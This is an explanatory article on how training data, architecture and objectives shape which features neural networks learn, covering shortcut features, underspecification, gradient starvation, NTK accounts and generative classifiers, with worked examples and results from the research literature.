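# How Training Data Determines the Features Neural Networks Learn and Their Accuracy Under Distribution Shift

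## Features, training data and distribution shift

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of hand-written rules. Its designers collect training data, and an automatic procedure adjusts the network until its outputs fit those data. In the process, the network learns features, which are properties of the input that it can compute and use, such as the shape of an object in a photograph or the grammatical subject of a sentence. Which features it learns matters most when inputs differ from the training data. Two networks with the same score on familiar pictures can give opposite answers on an unfamiliar picture if one network relies on the animal and the other on the grass behind it. Researchers therefore study how the choice of training data changes what a network learns, and how well they can predict its accuracy on unfamiliar inputs before running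 it on them.

### How training works

A network consists of layers. Each layer takes the numbers that the previous layer produced, forms weighted sums of them, and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function. The weights are the adjustable part. To adjust them, training needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. If inputs $x$ and their correct labels $y$ come from a training distribution $P$, the quantity to minimise is the expected loss, or risk, of the network $f$:

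$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(x), y)]$$

Nobody can compute this exactly, so training uses the average loss over the training examples. Gradient descent lowers this average in small steps. At each step, the computer calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, then adjusts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it. The network can learn to use any property of the input that helps lower the loss.

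Training a neural network involves random choices, including the starting weights and the order of the examples. A single number, the random seed, determines these choices, so two runs with the same data and code but different seeds end with different weights.

Most large models are trained in more than one stage. Pretraining, the long first stage, uses a broad collection of data. For a language model, this usually means predicting the next word or word fragment in a vast body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller dataset chosen for a particular task or style of behaviour. Most language models are transformers, a type of network that contains attention heads. For each word in a text, an attention head computes how much to draw on each of the other words it has access to, and passes on a weighted mix of information from them. To find out what a network has learned, researchers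 often train a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to detect a given feature from the network's internal numbers. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it.

### Core features and shortcut features

A core feature stays predictive of the right answer in the conditions where people will use the model. A shortcut feature, which many researchers call a spurious feature, predicts the answer in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals. It had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for instance from a metal token in the image, and this helped it predict pneumonia because the disease was more common at some hospitals than at others. It performed surprisingly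 poorly on scans from new hospitals.

Data from the same source as the training data are in-distribution (ID), and data from a different source are out-of-distribution (OOD). Distribution shift is the difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. Models are usually tested on ID data. The designer sets aside a random part of the collected data before training and measures accuracy on it afterwards. For the pneumonia classifier, the held-out scans carry the same hospital tokens as the training scans, so relying on the tokens as a shortcut improves its test accuracy.

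*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard illustration, a thought experiment in which a network is trained to tell cows from camels. Most of the cow photographs show green pasture and most of the camel photographs show desert, so the network learns to label green scenes "cow" and beige scenes "camel". In an extreme version, the training set has 500 cows, all on grass, and 500 camels, all on sand. An animal rule classifies these photographs by the animal's shape, while a background rule classifies them by the ground.

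| Photograph | In the training data? | Animal rule | Background rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | Yes | Cow (right) | Cow (right) |
| Camel on sand | Yes | Camel (right) | Camel (right) |
| Cow on sand | No | Cow (right) | Camel (wrong) |
| Camel on grass | No | Camel (right) | Cow (wrong) |

Both rules label all 1,000 training photographs correctly. They also label every held-out photograph correctly, because a random split preserves the pairings of animal and background. Adding a million more photographs with the same pairings would not change this. On the two unseen combinations, the animal rule scores 100% and the background rule 0%. If a share $s$ of the photographs in actual use have the familiar pairings, the background rule's accuracy is $s$, which cannot be determined from the training data.

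The training data include only two of the four combinations of animal and background, so a rule can give either answer for the other two and still fit the data perfectly. This leaves $2^2 = 4$ rules: the two in the table, one that answers "cow" only for a cow on grass, and one that answers "camel" only for a camel on sand. The number of such rules grows very quickly with the number of features. Ten yes-or-no features make 1,024 combinations, and if the training data cover 100 of them, $2^{924}$ rules have perfect training accuracy.

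If only 90% of the cows stand on grass and only 90% of the camels on sand, classifying by background is right for 90% of the training images, while classifying by animal is right for all of them, so the training loss favours the animal. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that a network may still rely on the background. Which feature the network relies on depends on each feature's predictivity (how often the feature alone gives the right label) and availability (how easily the network can extract and use it).

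### From the thought experiment to photographs

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) tested how well image classifiers recognize animals in new places. A commercial image tagger labeled a cow on an alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, but "cow" was not among its top five labels for two pictures of cows at the seaside. Three pictures are weak evidence, but the main experiment used images from camera traps, which are fixed cameras that wild animals trigger as they pass. A classifier for 15 kinds of animal had an error rate of 19.06% at the locations that supplied its training images and 41.04% at new locations in the same region. Cropping the images to the animals reduced the error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%. Scenery is probably not the whole explanation, because cropping removes most of it and the error rate still more than doubled at new locations.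 Lighting and camera angle also vary from place to place.

Later models trained on far more data showed the same weakness in a different form. The CounterAnimal dataset, described in *SwordBench* (2026), sorts photographs of 45 animals into common and uncommon settings. CLIP models, which learn by matching images to captions, did decently on the common settings and much worse on the uncommon ones. However, *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) argues that reliance on backgrounds cannot explain the entire gap in the models it examined.

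Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, tested 15 models that answer questions about images, none newer than early 2025. OpenAI's o3 answered 50.0% of questions correctly on synthetic images with a misleading element, such as an umbrella on a sunny day, compared with 85.5% on ordinary benchmark questions; random guessing would give 40.7%. Yang and colleagues started from GPT-4o's mistakes and kept only items on which at least one of three models, not including o3, did at least 30 percentage points worse with the misleading element than without it. The result shows that strong models of that time made these errors, but because the items were so heavily selected, it gives little indication of how common the errors were in ordinary use.

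Whether a feature counts as a shortcut depends on the task, as *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) illustrates with waterbirds and landbirds. Water in the background is a shortcut if the goal is to classify the birds by their bodies, but if the goal is to classify them by habitat, the water is the relevant feature and the body is the shortcut. The survey also distinguishes misleading correlations that exist in the world from those that data collection introduces. Waterbirds spend more time on water, so even a perfectly representative set of photographs contains that correlation. If only the waterbird photographs carry a photographer's signature, better sampling would remove the correlation.

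### Covariate shift and concept shift

Under covariate shift, $P(x)$, how often each input occurs, changes, but $P(y \mid x)$, the probability of each label given the input, stays the same. Under concept shift, $P(y \mid x)$ changes, so the right answer for the same input is different. Some authors use "concept shift" for any distribution shift, but the narrower sense is more useful here. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (Lyle, 2022) gives two everyday examples that fit these cases. When a hospital replaces an imaging device, the scans look different but the patients' diseases do not change, which is roughly covariate shift. When a person's taste in films changes with age, they rate the same film differently, which is concept shift.

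Concept shift can make additional training data harmful. Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2025), in *Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift*, showed this for a linear model in which a coefficient vector $\beta$ relates inputs to labels during training and a different vector $\tilde\beta$ relates them at test time. Let $\kappa$ be the length of $\tilde\beta$ divided by that of $\beta$, and $\theta$ the angle between them. When the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and the model is tuned optimally for the training distribution, more data improves test predictions only if $\kappa\cos\theta > 1/2$. If the vector keeps its length but turns by more than 60 degrees, adding training data always makes test predictions worse.

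Cows on sand are a case of covariate shift, at least for the whole image. A photograph of a cow on a beach would always have been labeled "cow", but the training set contained no such photographs. For a network that retains only the background, the same change amounts to concept shift, because grass always appeared with the label "cow" in training and always appears with "camel" once the pairings are swapped. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) repeats the general point, from earlier work by Johansson and colleagues, that covariate shift can hold for the raw inputs and fail for a representation that a model computes from them. The kind of shift a network faces therefore depends partly on the features it has learned.

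### Underspecification

The cow and camel data are an example of underspecification, in which several different solutions fit the training data equally well. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, compare it to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than independent equations. They apply the term to the whole training pipeline, which includes the data, the type of model and the training procedure. A pipeline is underspecified if it could return many predictors with about the same ID accuracy. When those predictors rely on different features, the pipeline may return one that does poorly under distribution shift even though a good one exists, because ID accuracy doesn't distinguish them.

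D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a structural conflict, in which the shortcut carries extra information about the training labels. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The marks record a doctor's judgement, which may rest on facts that the image does not contain, so the most accurate ID predictor has to use them. Retraining with another seed is unlikely to help, because every well-trained copy should share the defect. Under underspecification, by contrast, D'Amour and colleagues found that networks identical except for the seed performed similarly on ID tests but differently on shifted ones. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) conclude in *Predicting is not Understanding* that ID performance cannot identify the best model for OOD data without additional assumptions.

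### Why guarantees need assumptions

Let $P$ be the training distribution and $Q$ the distribution in use. The risk in use is then

$$R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + \Delta_{P\to Q}(f)$$

where, in the notation of *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), $\Delta_{P\to Q}(f)$ is the price of changing distributions. Classical learning theory bounds the gap between the error on a sample and $R_P(f)$. It has nothing to offer on $\Delta$.

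*Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) gives an example in which changing one pixel could make a classifier mislabel every photograph. Suppose that every training photograph of a cat or dog happens to have a red pixel in its top-left corner. A classifier could learn to label the animal correctly whatever the pixel's color, or to label it correctly when the pixel is red and swap the labels when it is yellow. Both rules fit all the training data. Aaronson and colleagues connect the second, contrived-looking rule to a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed in 1946. Goodman defined "grue" as green until some future date and blue afterwards, and observed that every green emerald seen so far supports "emeralds are grue" as well as "emeralds are green". Preferring the simpler hypothesis does not by itself rule out "grue", because "green" would need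 the complicated definition for a person whose basic vocabulary contained "grue" instead.

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) proves that assuming covariate shift is not enough to guarantee success, even if the learner also sees unlabelled examples from the new distribution. The two input distributions must also be similar, and some available classifier must do well on both. *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift* (Ruan, Dubois and Maddison, 2022) considers a learner that knows nothing about the target distribution. It shows that, under minor assumptions, for every new domain outside the training data's range where the learned representation beats a constant one (which discards the input), there are many domains where it does worse.

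Aaronson and colleagues prove a guarantee by assuming that the true rule depends on at most $k$ of $n$ features and that the learner considers only rules of that kind. With enough examples (the number grows with $k \log n$), any such rule that fits the training data will, with high probability, have low error on every new distribution that matches the training distribution on the features used by the learned rule and the true rule. All other features may change arbitrarily. In the cows and camels example, the guarantee covers a network that has learned the animal rule on any background, as long as the proportion of cows stays the same. It covers a network that has learned the background rule only if the joint distribution of animals and backgrounds stays the same, which rules out a shift to cows on beaches. Knowing whether the guarantee applies to a particular shift therefore requires knowing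 which features the network uses, and this can't be determined from training accuracy.

### From data to behaviour

In the position paper *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue that patterns in the data shape a network's internal structure, which in turn determines how the network behaves on new inputs. They concede that the science of both steps is immature. But their account explains why designers who choose the training data control the network's behavior only indirectly, since the data affects behavior through the internal structure. The same holds for fine-tuning on chosen examples and for training on human preferences, which they regard as ways of changing the data distribution that the model effectively learns from.

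A designer can change the training data in four main ways. In the example of cows and camels, the designer could label the animal and the ground separately, so that a network has to represent both. They could change the proportions by adding fifty cows on sand to the five hundred on grass. They could change the images themselves, for instance by pasting the animals onto random backgrounds. They could also change the order, so that the unusual pairings come early or late in training.

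Architecture, training objective, optimiser settings and chance also affect which features a network learns. Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple network, in which every unit connects to every pixel, to tell stars from moons, and it learned to classify them by their position in the image. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, could not have used position in this way. The most common loss for classification tends to make a network stop learning once it has found one simple predictor, so a second, equally good feature may go unused. Optimiser settings, such as the size of each gradient step, influence whether a network learns simple shared patterns or complex ones. When the data, architecture and objective are compatible with several rules, the random seed can determine which one the network learns.

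## Why networks prefer some predictive features to others

Networks trained to classify animals in photographs often rely on the background even when the animal is the better predictor of the label, so predictive power can't be the only thing that determines which features they use. Here, "prefers" means only that a network's outputs depend more on one feature, such as the background, than on another, such as the animal.

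### Predictivity and availability

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, built artificial datasets in which they could set predictivity and availability separately. Each example has a label $y$, either $-1$ or $+1$, and two hidden numbers, a core feature $z_c$ and a shortcut feature $z_s$. Within each class, both numbers follow bell curves with variance 1, centred on $y\mu_c$ and $y\mu_s$, and have correlation $\sigma_{sc}$. A feature's predictivity $\rho$ is the probability that its sign matches the label, and choosing $\rho$ fixes the class mean:

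$$\mu = \sqrt{2}\,\operatorname{erf}^{-1}(2\rho - 1)$$

The network does not receive these two numbers directly. It receives a list of 100 numbers,

$$x = \alpha_s w_s z_s + \alpha_c w_c z_c,$$

where $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random directions of length 1. The factors $\alpha_s$ and $\alpha_c$ are the amplification of each feature. Raising one of them is like making a feature larger in an image, or repeating it in more places. A feature can also have nesting, which means that it passes through several layers of a random nonlinear network before it enters $x$, so that a model has to undo those layers to recover it. Amplification and nesting change a feature's availability but not its predictivity.

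Because the two features are correlated, even the optimal classifier uses the shortcut to some extent, so Hermann and colleagues compare the network with that classifier. They test both on a grid of 900 points and compute each one's reliance, a score that runs from $-1$ if the answers follow only the core feature to $+1$ if they follow only the shortcut. The shortcut bias is the network's reliance minus the optimal classifier's.

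### A worked example

Suppose the core feature has predictivity 0.9, the shortcut 0.85, and their correlation is 0.6. The class means are then about 1.28 and 1.04. For data of this form, the optimal classifier is linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which adds up the two features with weights proportional to

$$\mu_c - \sigma_{sc}\,\mu_s \approx 0.66 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mu_s - \sigma_{sc}\,\mu_c \approx 0.27.$$

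So the core feature should count about two and a half times as much as the shortcut. The table compares this weighting with three others, both on data like the training data and on data in which the shortcut points to the wrong class. In the second case, the shortcut's class means swap signs and everything else stays the same.

| Weighting | Accuracy on familiar data | Accuracy with the shortcut reversed |
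|---|---|---|
| Core feature only | 90.0% | 90% |
| Optimal (0.66 to 0.27) | 90.7% | 75% |
| Equal weights | 90.2% | 55% |
| Shortcut only | 85.0% | 15% |

Equal weights reduce accuracy by half a percentage point on data like the training data, so an ordinary test set would barely show the difference. After the reversal, they reduce accuracy by 20 points.

Amplifying the shortcut by a factor of 64 doesn't change the optimal classifier's predictions, since the classifier can divide its weight on the shortcut by 64. But it does change how quickly gradient descent learns the shortcut. In a linear model, each update to the shortcut's weight becomes 64 times as large, and that weight is then multiplied by an input 64 times as large. The shortcut's influence on the output therefore starts out growing $64^2 = 4{,}096$ times as fast. Given enough time, a linear model trained on squared error still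 reaches the optimal weights, and Hermann and colleagues found that linear models were relatively unbiased.

Networks with even one nonlinear hidden layer preferred the amplified feature when both features had predictivity 0.9, and with enough amplification they preferred the shortcut even when it was less predictive. One network plotted in the paper had a shortcut bias of 0.53. By comparison, a network that relied equally on both features in the worked example would have a bias of about 0.67, because the optimal classifier's reliance there is about $-0.67$. With amplification fixed at 64 and the shortcut's predictivity at 0.85, deeper networks were more biased than shallow ones. As expected, networks also preferred a feature with little nesting to one nested under several layers.

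### From artificial data to photographs

In images, the natural counterpart of amplification is size. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, on pictures containing a circle, whose colour carried the shortcut, and a square, whose colour carried the core feature. The larger the circle was relative to the square, the more the network relied on the circle's colour. When the circle was four times the size of the square, the network relied more on the circle's colour even when it was less predictive than the square's. Backgrounds usually fill more of a photograph than the animals in front of them, so size may be part of why networks pick up on scenery.

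The Waterbirds dataset, which combines cut-out birds with land and water backgrounds, allows a more direct test. Hermann and colleagues kept the bird's predictivity at 0.99 and varied the background's. As the background became more predictive, accuracy fell on images where bird and background disagreed, much more steeply than it would for an optimal classifier. They then made the background less available. Enlarging the bird, deleting patches of background, removing its colour, blurring it or adding noise all made the networks rely more on the bird. These changes had the same effect on a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, although pretraining somewhat reduced the reliance on the background. This is fairly strong evidence that availability matters in photographs, since the background predicted the label equally well before and after each change.

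It does leave availability largely unexplained. Several groups have proposed explanations of what makes a feature available, and most of them describe different parts of the training process.

### Features that are easy before training

Networks may prefer some predictive features because those features are easier to decode before training begins. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) fitted linear probes to untrained image networks and found that the probes decoded colour best, then shape, then texture. They then trained networks on images in which two of these features predicted the label perfectly. The networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture, the same order as before training. In some layers, the less favoured feature became harder to decode than it had been before training.

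A second experiment measured which feature networks used. Half of each 32-bit input encoded an easy feature, which a single linear layer can extract. The other half encoded a hard feature based on exclusive-or (whether exactly one of two bits is on), which no linear layer can extract. Networks preferred the easy feature even when its predictivity was 0.8 and the hard feature's was 0.9. Hermann and Lampinen suggest probing an untrained network to guess, with little compute, which features it will rely on after training.

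*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines an easy feature more exactly, by counting the straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible with that feature alone. A feature that is positive for one class and negative for the other needs one piece, while a feature whose values alternate between the classes in five separate bands needs four.

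In one test of whether networks prefer simpler features, each image was a handwritten digit stacked on top of a photograph. One class always showed a zero above a car and the other a one above a truck, so either half was enough to predict the label. After training, shuffling the digits across the test images lowered accuracy to chance, while shuffling the vehicles made essentially no difference, which means that the networks ignored the vehicles. On synthetic data, networks relied on a simple feature that could reach at most 95% accuracy and ignored more complex ones that could reach 100%. Training several networks and combining their answers did not fix this.

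Linear pieces are hard to count outside toy datasets, and researchers have not agreed on another measure of simplicity. Candidates include low frequency, short description length and the local learning coefficient (LLC), which is lower for simpler trained solutions. A definition of simplicity also doesn't explain why a network that has learned the easy feature fails to learn the hard one too.

### Gradient starvation

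The most direct answer concerns the loss. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) coined the term "gradient starvation" for the way frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, worked out the theory for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. With two classes, the loss on one example is

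$$\ell = \log(1 + e^{-m}), \qquad m = y f(x),$$

where $m$, the margin, is large when the network is confidently right. The strength with which the example pushes on the weights is

$$\left|\frac{d\ell}{dm}\right| = \frac{1}{1 + e^{m}}.$$

Take a cow on grass, with the animal and the background both predictive.

1. At the start the margin is about 0, so the example pushes with strength 0.5. The push acts on every weight that could raise the margin, including those for the animal and those for the grass.
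2. The grass is more available, so the weights that respond to it raise the margin faster.
3. Once the grass alone has brought the margin to 5, the strength is $1/(1+e^5) \approx 0.007$. The example now pushes about 75 times more weakly than at the start.
4. The weaker push applies to the animal as well. The network has hardly begun to learn the animal, and the examples that could teach it have almost stopped contributing.

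A network that relies on the background misclassifies a cow on sand with high confidence. At a margin near $-5$, the gradient of the logistic loss with respect to the margin has a magnitude of about 0.99, so the example strongly influences training. Such exceptions can lead the network to learn the core feature, but a large network may instead memorise them if there are only a few.

Pezeshki and colleagues make this precise for networks so wide that their output is nearly linear in their weights. They say that feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if strengthening $i$ lowers the fully trained network's response to $j$:

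$$\frac{dz_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0,$$

where $s_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $z_j^*$ the final response to feature $j$. For two features of unequal strength that occur in the same examples, they prove that the stronger one starves the weaker. They also show the effect in a network with 500 hidden units that separates two classes of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. They then shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line just fitted between the classes, and the network stopped using the vertical coordinate. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard forms of regularisation did not bring it back.

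A penalty on large outputs, called spectral decoupling, did bring it back. The penalty stops margins from growing without limit, so examples keep contributing to the gradient after the network has fitted them.

Starvation in this form cannot fully explain the bias, because Hermann and colleagues still found one when they trained their networks on squared error instead of cross-entropy. They also point out that "strength" in this theory mixes predictivity with availability, so a designer can't use it to determine which of the two to change.

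### Geometric and statistical skews

The explanations so far rely on one feature being simpler or stronger than another. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, asked whether linear classifiers would use a shortcut even when the core feature is simple and always right. The simplest version of the cow and camel problem has only four distinct points, one for each pairing of animal and background. With enough cross-entropy training, a linear classifier approaches the boundary with the widest margin. For these four points, that boundary ignores the background, no matter how unevenly the training examples are divided among the pairings. Real data must therefore have some property that this version lacks, and Nagarajan and colleagues identify two candidates.

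One is a geometric skew. Real cows are not identical, and fitting many varied examples takes larger weights than fitting a few. A classifier can pay for large weights on the animal and fit everything that way. Or it can put a moderate weight on the background, which handles the majority of examples, and add small weights on the animal to fix the exceptions. The route through the background needs smaller weights overall, and for linear classifiers smaller weights are the same thing as a wider margin. Let $r$ be the size of the weights needed to fit only the exceptions from the animal, divided by the size needed to fit all the examples that way. If the background takes the values $\pm 1$, its weight $w_{\text{sp}}$ satisfies

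$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_{\text{sp}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1.$$

With $r = 0.04$, the weight is at least 0.6. Switching the background then lowers the margin by at least 1.2, which misclassifies every example that had the minimum margin of 1.

The other candidate is a statistical skew, which arises because training stops after a finite time. Suppose a share $p$ of the examples show the animal on its usual background. The first gradient step moves the weights for animal and background in the ratio 1 to $2p-1$, or 1 to 0.8 when $p = 0.9$. Later steps undo this, but the background's relative influence shrinks only in proportion to $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is training time. Halving it requires squaring the training time, for example from 1,000 to 1,000,000.

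To isolate this effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of every image, one with the shortcut agreeing with the label and one with it disagreeing. They then duplicated the agreeing copies until these outnumbered the others by ten to one. Duplicates add no new images, so they don't change the geometry. Networks trained on the unbalanced set still relied more on the shortcut, both for handwritten digits and for small colour photographs. The number of copies of each image in a dataset therefore matters, as well as which images it contains.

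### The neural tangent kernel account

A more general theory uses the neural tangent kernel (NTK), a function $k(x, x')$ that measures how much a training step on input $x'$ changes the network's output on input $x$. In extremely wide networks the kernel stays almost constant during training, and the network's error splits into independent patterns over the data. The error along pattern $i$ shrinks with training time $t$ as $e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda_i$ is the kernel's eigenvalue for that pattern. The network therefore learns patterns with larger eigenvalues faster.

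Hermann and colleagues used the kernel to study how a two-layer network responds to rescaling a feature. For linear networks, they proved that amplification produces no bias. For networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, the feature with the larger product of amplification and class mean has more influence. In the worked example above, the shortcut would need an amplification of only $1.28/1.04 \approx 1.24$ relative to the core feature to have more influence. This figure is only a rough guide, because the proof approximates the ReLU kernel, assumes little spread within each class, and finds a difference only in the ninth derivative of its sensitivity measure. The proof gives little information about the size of the bias beyond its direction.

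Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, extended the account to data that fall into clusters of unequal size, such as many waterbirds on water and few on land. In a linear network, directions that point towards large clusters have large eigenvalues, so the network learns them first. Their less obvious result concerns the end of training. If the cluster centres are at right angles to one another and have length 1, cluster $k$ contains a share $\pi_k$ of the data, and the average variance within clusters is $\sigma^2$, then the final weight on the direction of cluster $k$ has size

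$$|w_k| = \frac{\pi_k}{\sigma^2 + \pi_k}.$$

If the variance is 0.5, a cluster with 45% of the data has a weight of about 0.47 and one with 5% has a weight of about 0.09, a ratio of more than five to one. If the variance is 0.01, the weights are about 0.98 and 0.83. Cluster size therefore has a large effect on the weights when clusters are spread out, as they are in real photographs, but little effect when they are tight.

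This is consistent with the finding that linear networks are unbiased, because amplification doesn't change the optimal linear classifier, whereas cluster size does. A network can therefore minimise the training loss perfectly and still rely on the shortcut. Lim and colleagues also show that spectral decoupling is limited, because as its penalty grows, the network approaches the solution for squared error, which also favours large clusters.

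They then measured availability on real data by how closely a set of labels lines up with the kernel's top patterns. For ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits, the shortcut labels lined up better than the true ones. But they had picked the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions, so the test only confirmed shortcuts they had already found. The test can also miss a shortcut when a stronger one is present.

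The kernel theory treats a network's features as fixed, but real networks' features change during training. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, tracked a network as it learned to classify coloured digits. It learned the colour almost at once, and the digit's shape became dominant only later. Adding random noise to the images increased the shortcut bias, even though the noise carried no information about the label. Computing each update from a smaller batch of examples reduced the bias. Their theoretical explanation relies on the strong assumption that separate parts of the network handle the shortcut and the core feature.

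### Parity experiments with transformers

Most of this work concerns image classifiers or multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are small networks of fully connected layers. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, compared MLPs with small transformers on features whose difficulty can be set exactly. Each feature is computed from a string of $d$ bits. A hidden rule selects half of the bits, and the feature's value depends on whether they contain an odd or even number of ones. Changing any selected bit flips the value, so a network has to find all of them. Longer strings make a feature less available, and randomly flipping some labels makes it less predictive.

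Transformers handled noisy labels better than MLPs, which tended to memorise them, but MLPs did better on long strings. MLPs also improved steadily with more data. They reliably learned strings of up to 16 bits with 8,000 training examples, and up to 22 bits with ten times as many.

More training data could lower a transformer's accuracy. The table gives accuracy on 18-bit strings, where guessing scores 50%. In one set of runs, every transformer trained for 10,000 steps, while in the other, the number of steps grew with the dataset so that the network saw each example about 320 times.

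| Training examples | 10,000 steps: training / test | Steps scaled to data: training / test |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3% / 53.7% | 81.7% / 49.4% |
| 8,000 | 88.9% / 75.7% | 86.7% / 70.5% |
| 24,000 | 59.4% / 54.9% | 79.2% / 61.0% |
| 80,000 | 50.6% / 50.1% | 100% / 100% |

The two settings are the same at 8,000 examples, so gaps of about five points are variation between runs. With 2,400 examples and 10,000 steps, the transformer memorised its training set. With 80,000 examples, it had not begun to fit the training set when the steps ran out. Given enough steps, the larger dataset gave much better results. Paren concludes that varied data slow the transformer's optimisation, but does not claim that they lower the accuracy it can finally reach. Some slowing remained even when the number of steps was scaled with the dataset. On 22-bit strings, training accuracy was 90.4% with 24,000 examples,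 but 77.1% with 240,000 examples and ten times as many steps. One remedy was to train on a tenth of the data for 90% of the steps, then switch to the full set.

Paren also tested whether networks learn a core feature when shortcuts are available. The shortcuts were five short strings, each with predictivity 0.6, and the core feature was one longer string that always predicted the label. With 8,000 examples, the MLP and the transformer both reached about 99.9% training accuracy but mostly failed to learn the core feature when it had 10 or more bits. Unlimited fresh data helped the MLP but often hurt the transformer.

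The architectures were not evenly matched, because at the same width setting the transformer had about 35 times as many parameters, and it also used a different learning rate and more regularisation. Parity is also unusually hard to learn, since no part of the selected set gives any information about the answer. Still, the results suggest that availability does not depend on the data alone. One architecture can learn a string that another cannot, and a network can sometimes learn a string only if it trains for longer.

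### Features that do not predict the label

*Feature Contamination* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) shows that networks also learn features with no correlation to the label, whereas every wrongly learned feature discussed so far was at least somewhat predictive in training. In the paper's model, core features determine the label perfectly, and background features vary independently of it. Both kinds have strengths between 0 and 1 during training, but the background strengths become negative at test time.

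The cause is that a ReLU unit learns only from the examples that activate it. Suppose a unit is active only for cows. Each cow moves the unit's weights towards whatever the photograph contains, including the background. Camels would move the background weights the other way, but they don't activate the unit, so they contribute nothing. If core and background features are equally strong on average, the unit's weights on both start growing at the same rate. At test time, the altered backgrounds lower the unit's input and interfere with its response to the core features. In a linear network, cows and camels both contribute, so the background contributions cancel, and Zhang and colleagues prove that the problem does not arise.

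Zhang and colleagues have less direct evidence that this matters in practice. They trained new networks to reproduce the internal representations of CLIP and similar pretrained models, which hold up well under distribution shift. The copies roughly matched the originals on familiar data. On shifted versions of ImageNet, they closed only about half the gap in effective robustness (OOD accuracy beyond what ID accuracy would predict) between ordinary networks and the originals. Zhang and colleagues argue that shortcuts in the representations should affect copy and original alike, and so cannot explain the difference. That seems right, but it doesn't show that contamination is the cause. The theoretical result is still a problem for dataset design, because removing every correlation between background and label would not be enough to stop a network from learning background features.

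### The same data with a different objective

One way to test how much these preferences depend on the data is to keep the data fixed and change what the network has to learn from them. An ordinary classifier learns $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of each label given the input. A generative classifier learns $p(x \mid y)$, the probability of the input given each label. To classify a photograph, it computes the photograph's probability under the labels "cow" and "camel", then uses Bayes' rule to pick the label. To model pictures of cows, it has to learn more than the grass, even though grass may be enough to tell cows from camels.

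Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, trained both kinds of classifier from scratch on five benchmarks. For the generative classifiers, they used image generators for pictures and a small language model for text. In the table, "shifted" means accuracy at a new hospital for Camelyon and worst-group accuracy (accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst) for the other benchmarks.

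| Benchmark | Ordinary: familiar / shifted | Generative: familiar / shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% / 32.2% | 96.8% / 79.4% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 92.4% / 50.5% | 91.2% / 69.4% |
| Camelyon (tissue slides) | 95.2% / 78.3% | 98.3% / 90.8% |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 51.1% / 27.5% | 62.8% / 35.8% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 90.6% / 53.3% | 79.8% / 61.4% |

The generative classifiers did better under shift on all five benchmarks. On Waterbirds and FMoW, however, they were also more accurate on familiar data and followed the same trend as ordinary classifiers, so those gains don't show any special resistance to shortcuts. CelebA and CivilComments are better evidence, since accuracy rose under shift but not on familiar data. Even so, an ordinary classifier that gave both classes equal weight reached 68.9% on CelebA, almost the same as the generative one, and on CivilComments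 the generative classifier's accuracy on familiar data fell by nearly 11 points.

The most informative comparison used one architecture of one size on CivilComments and changed only the objective. Worst-group accuracy was 35.7% with the ordinary objective and 61.4% with the generative one. Training the ordinary classifier to model the text as well, without conditioning on the label, left its accuracy at 35.4%, so the gain did not come from learning more about the inputs. Li, Kumar and Pathak also measured the gradients from examples in which the shortcut works. These quickly faded towards zero in the ordinary classifier, as gradient starvation would predict, but not in the generative classifier, because a generative model can always make an example a little more probable.

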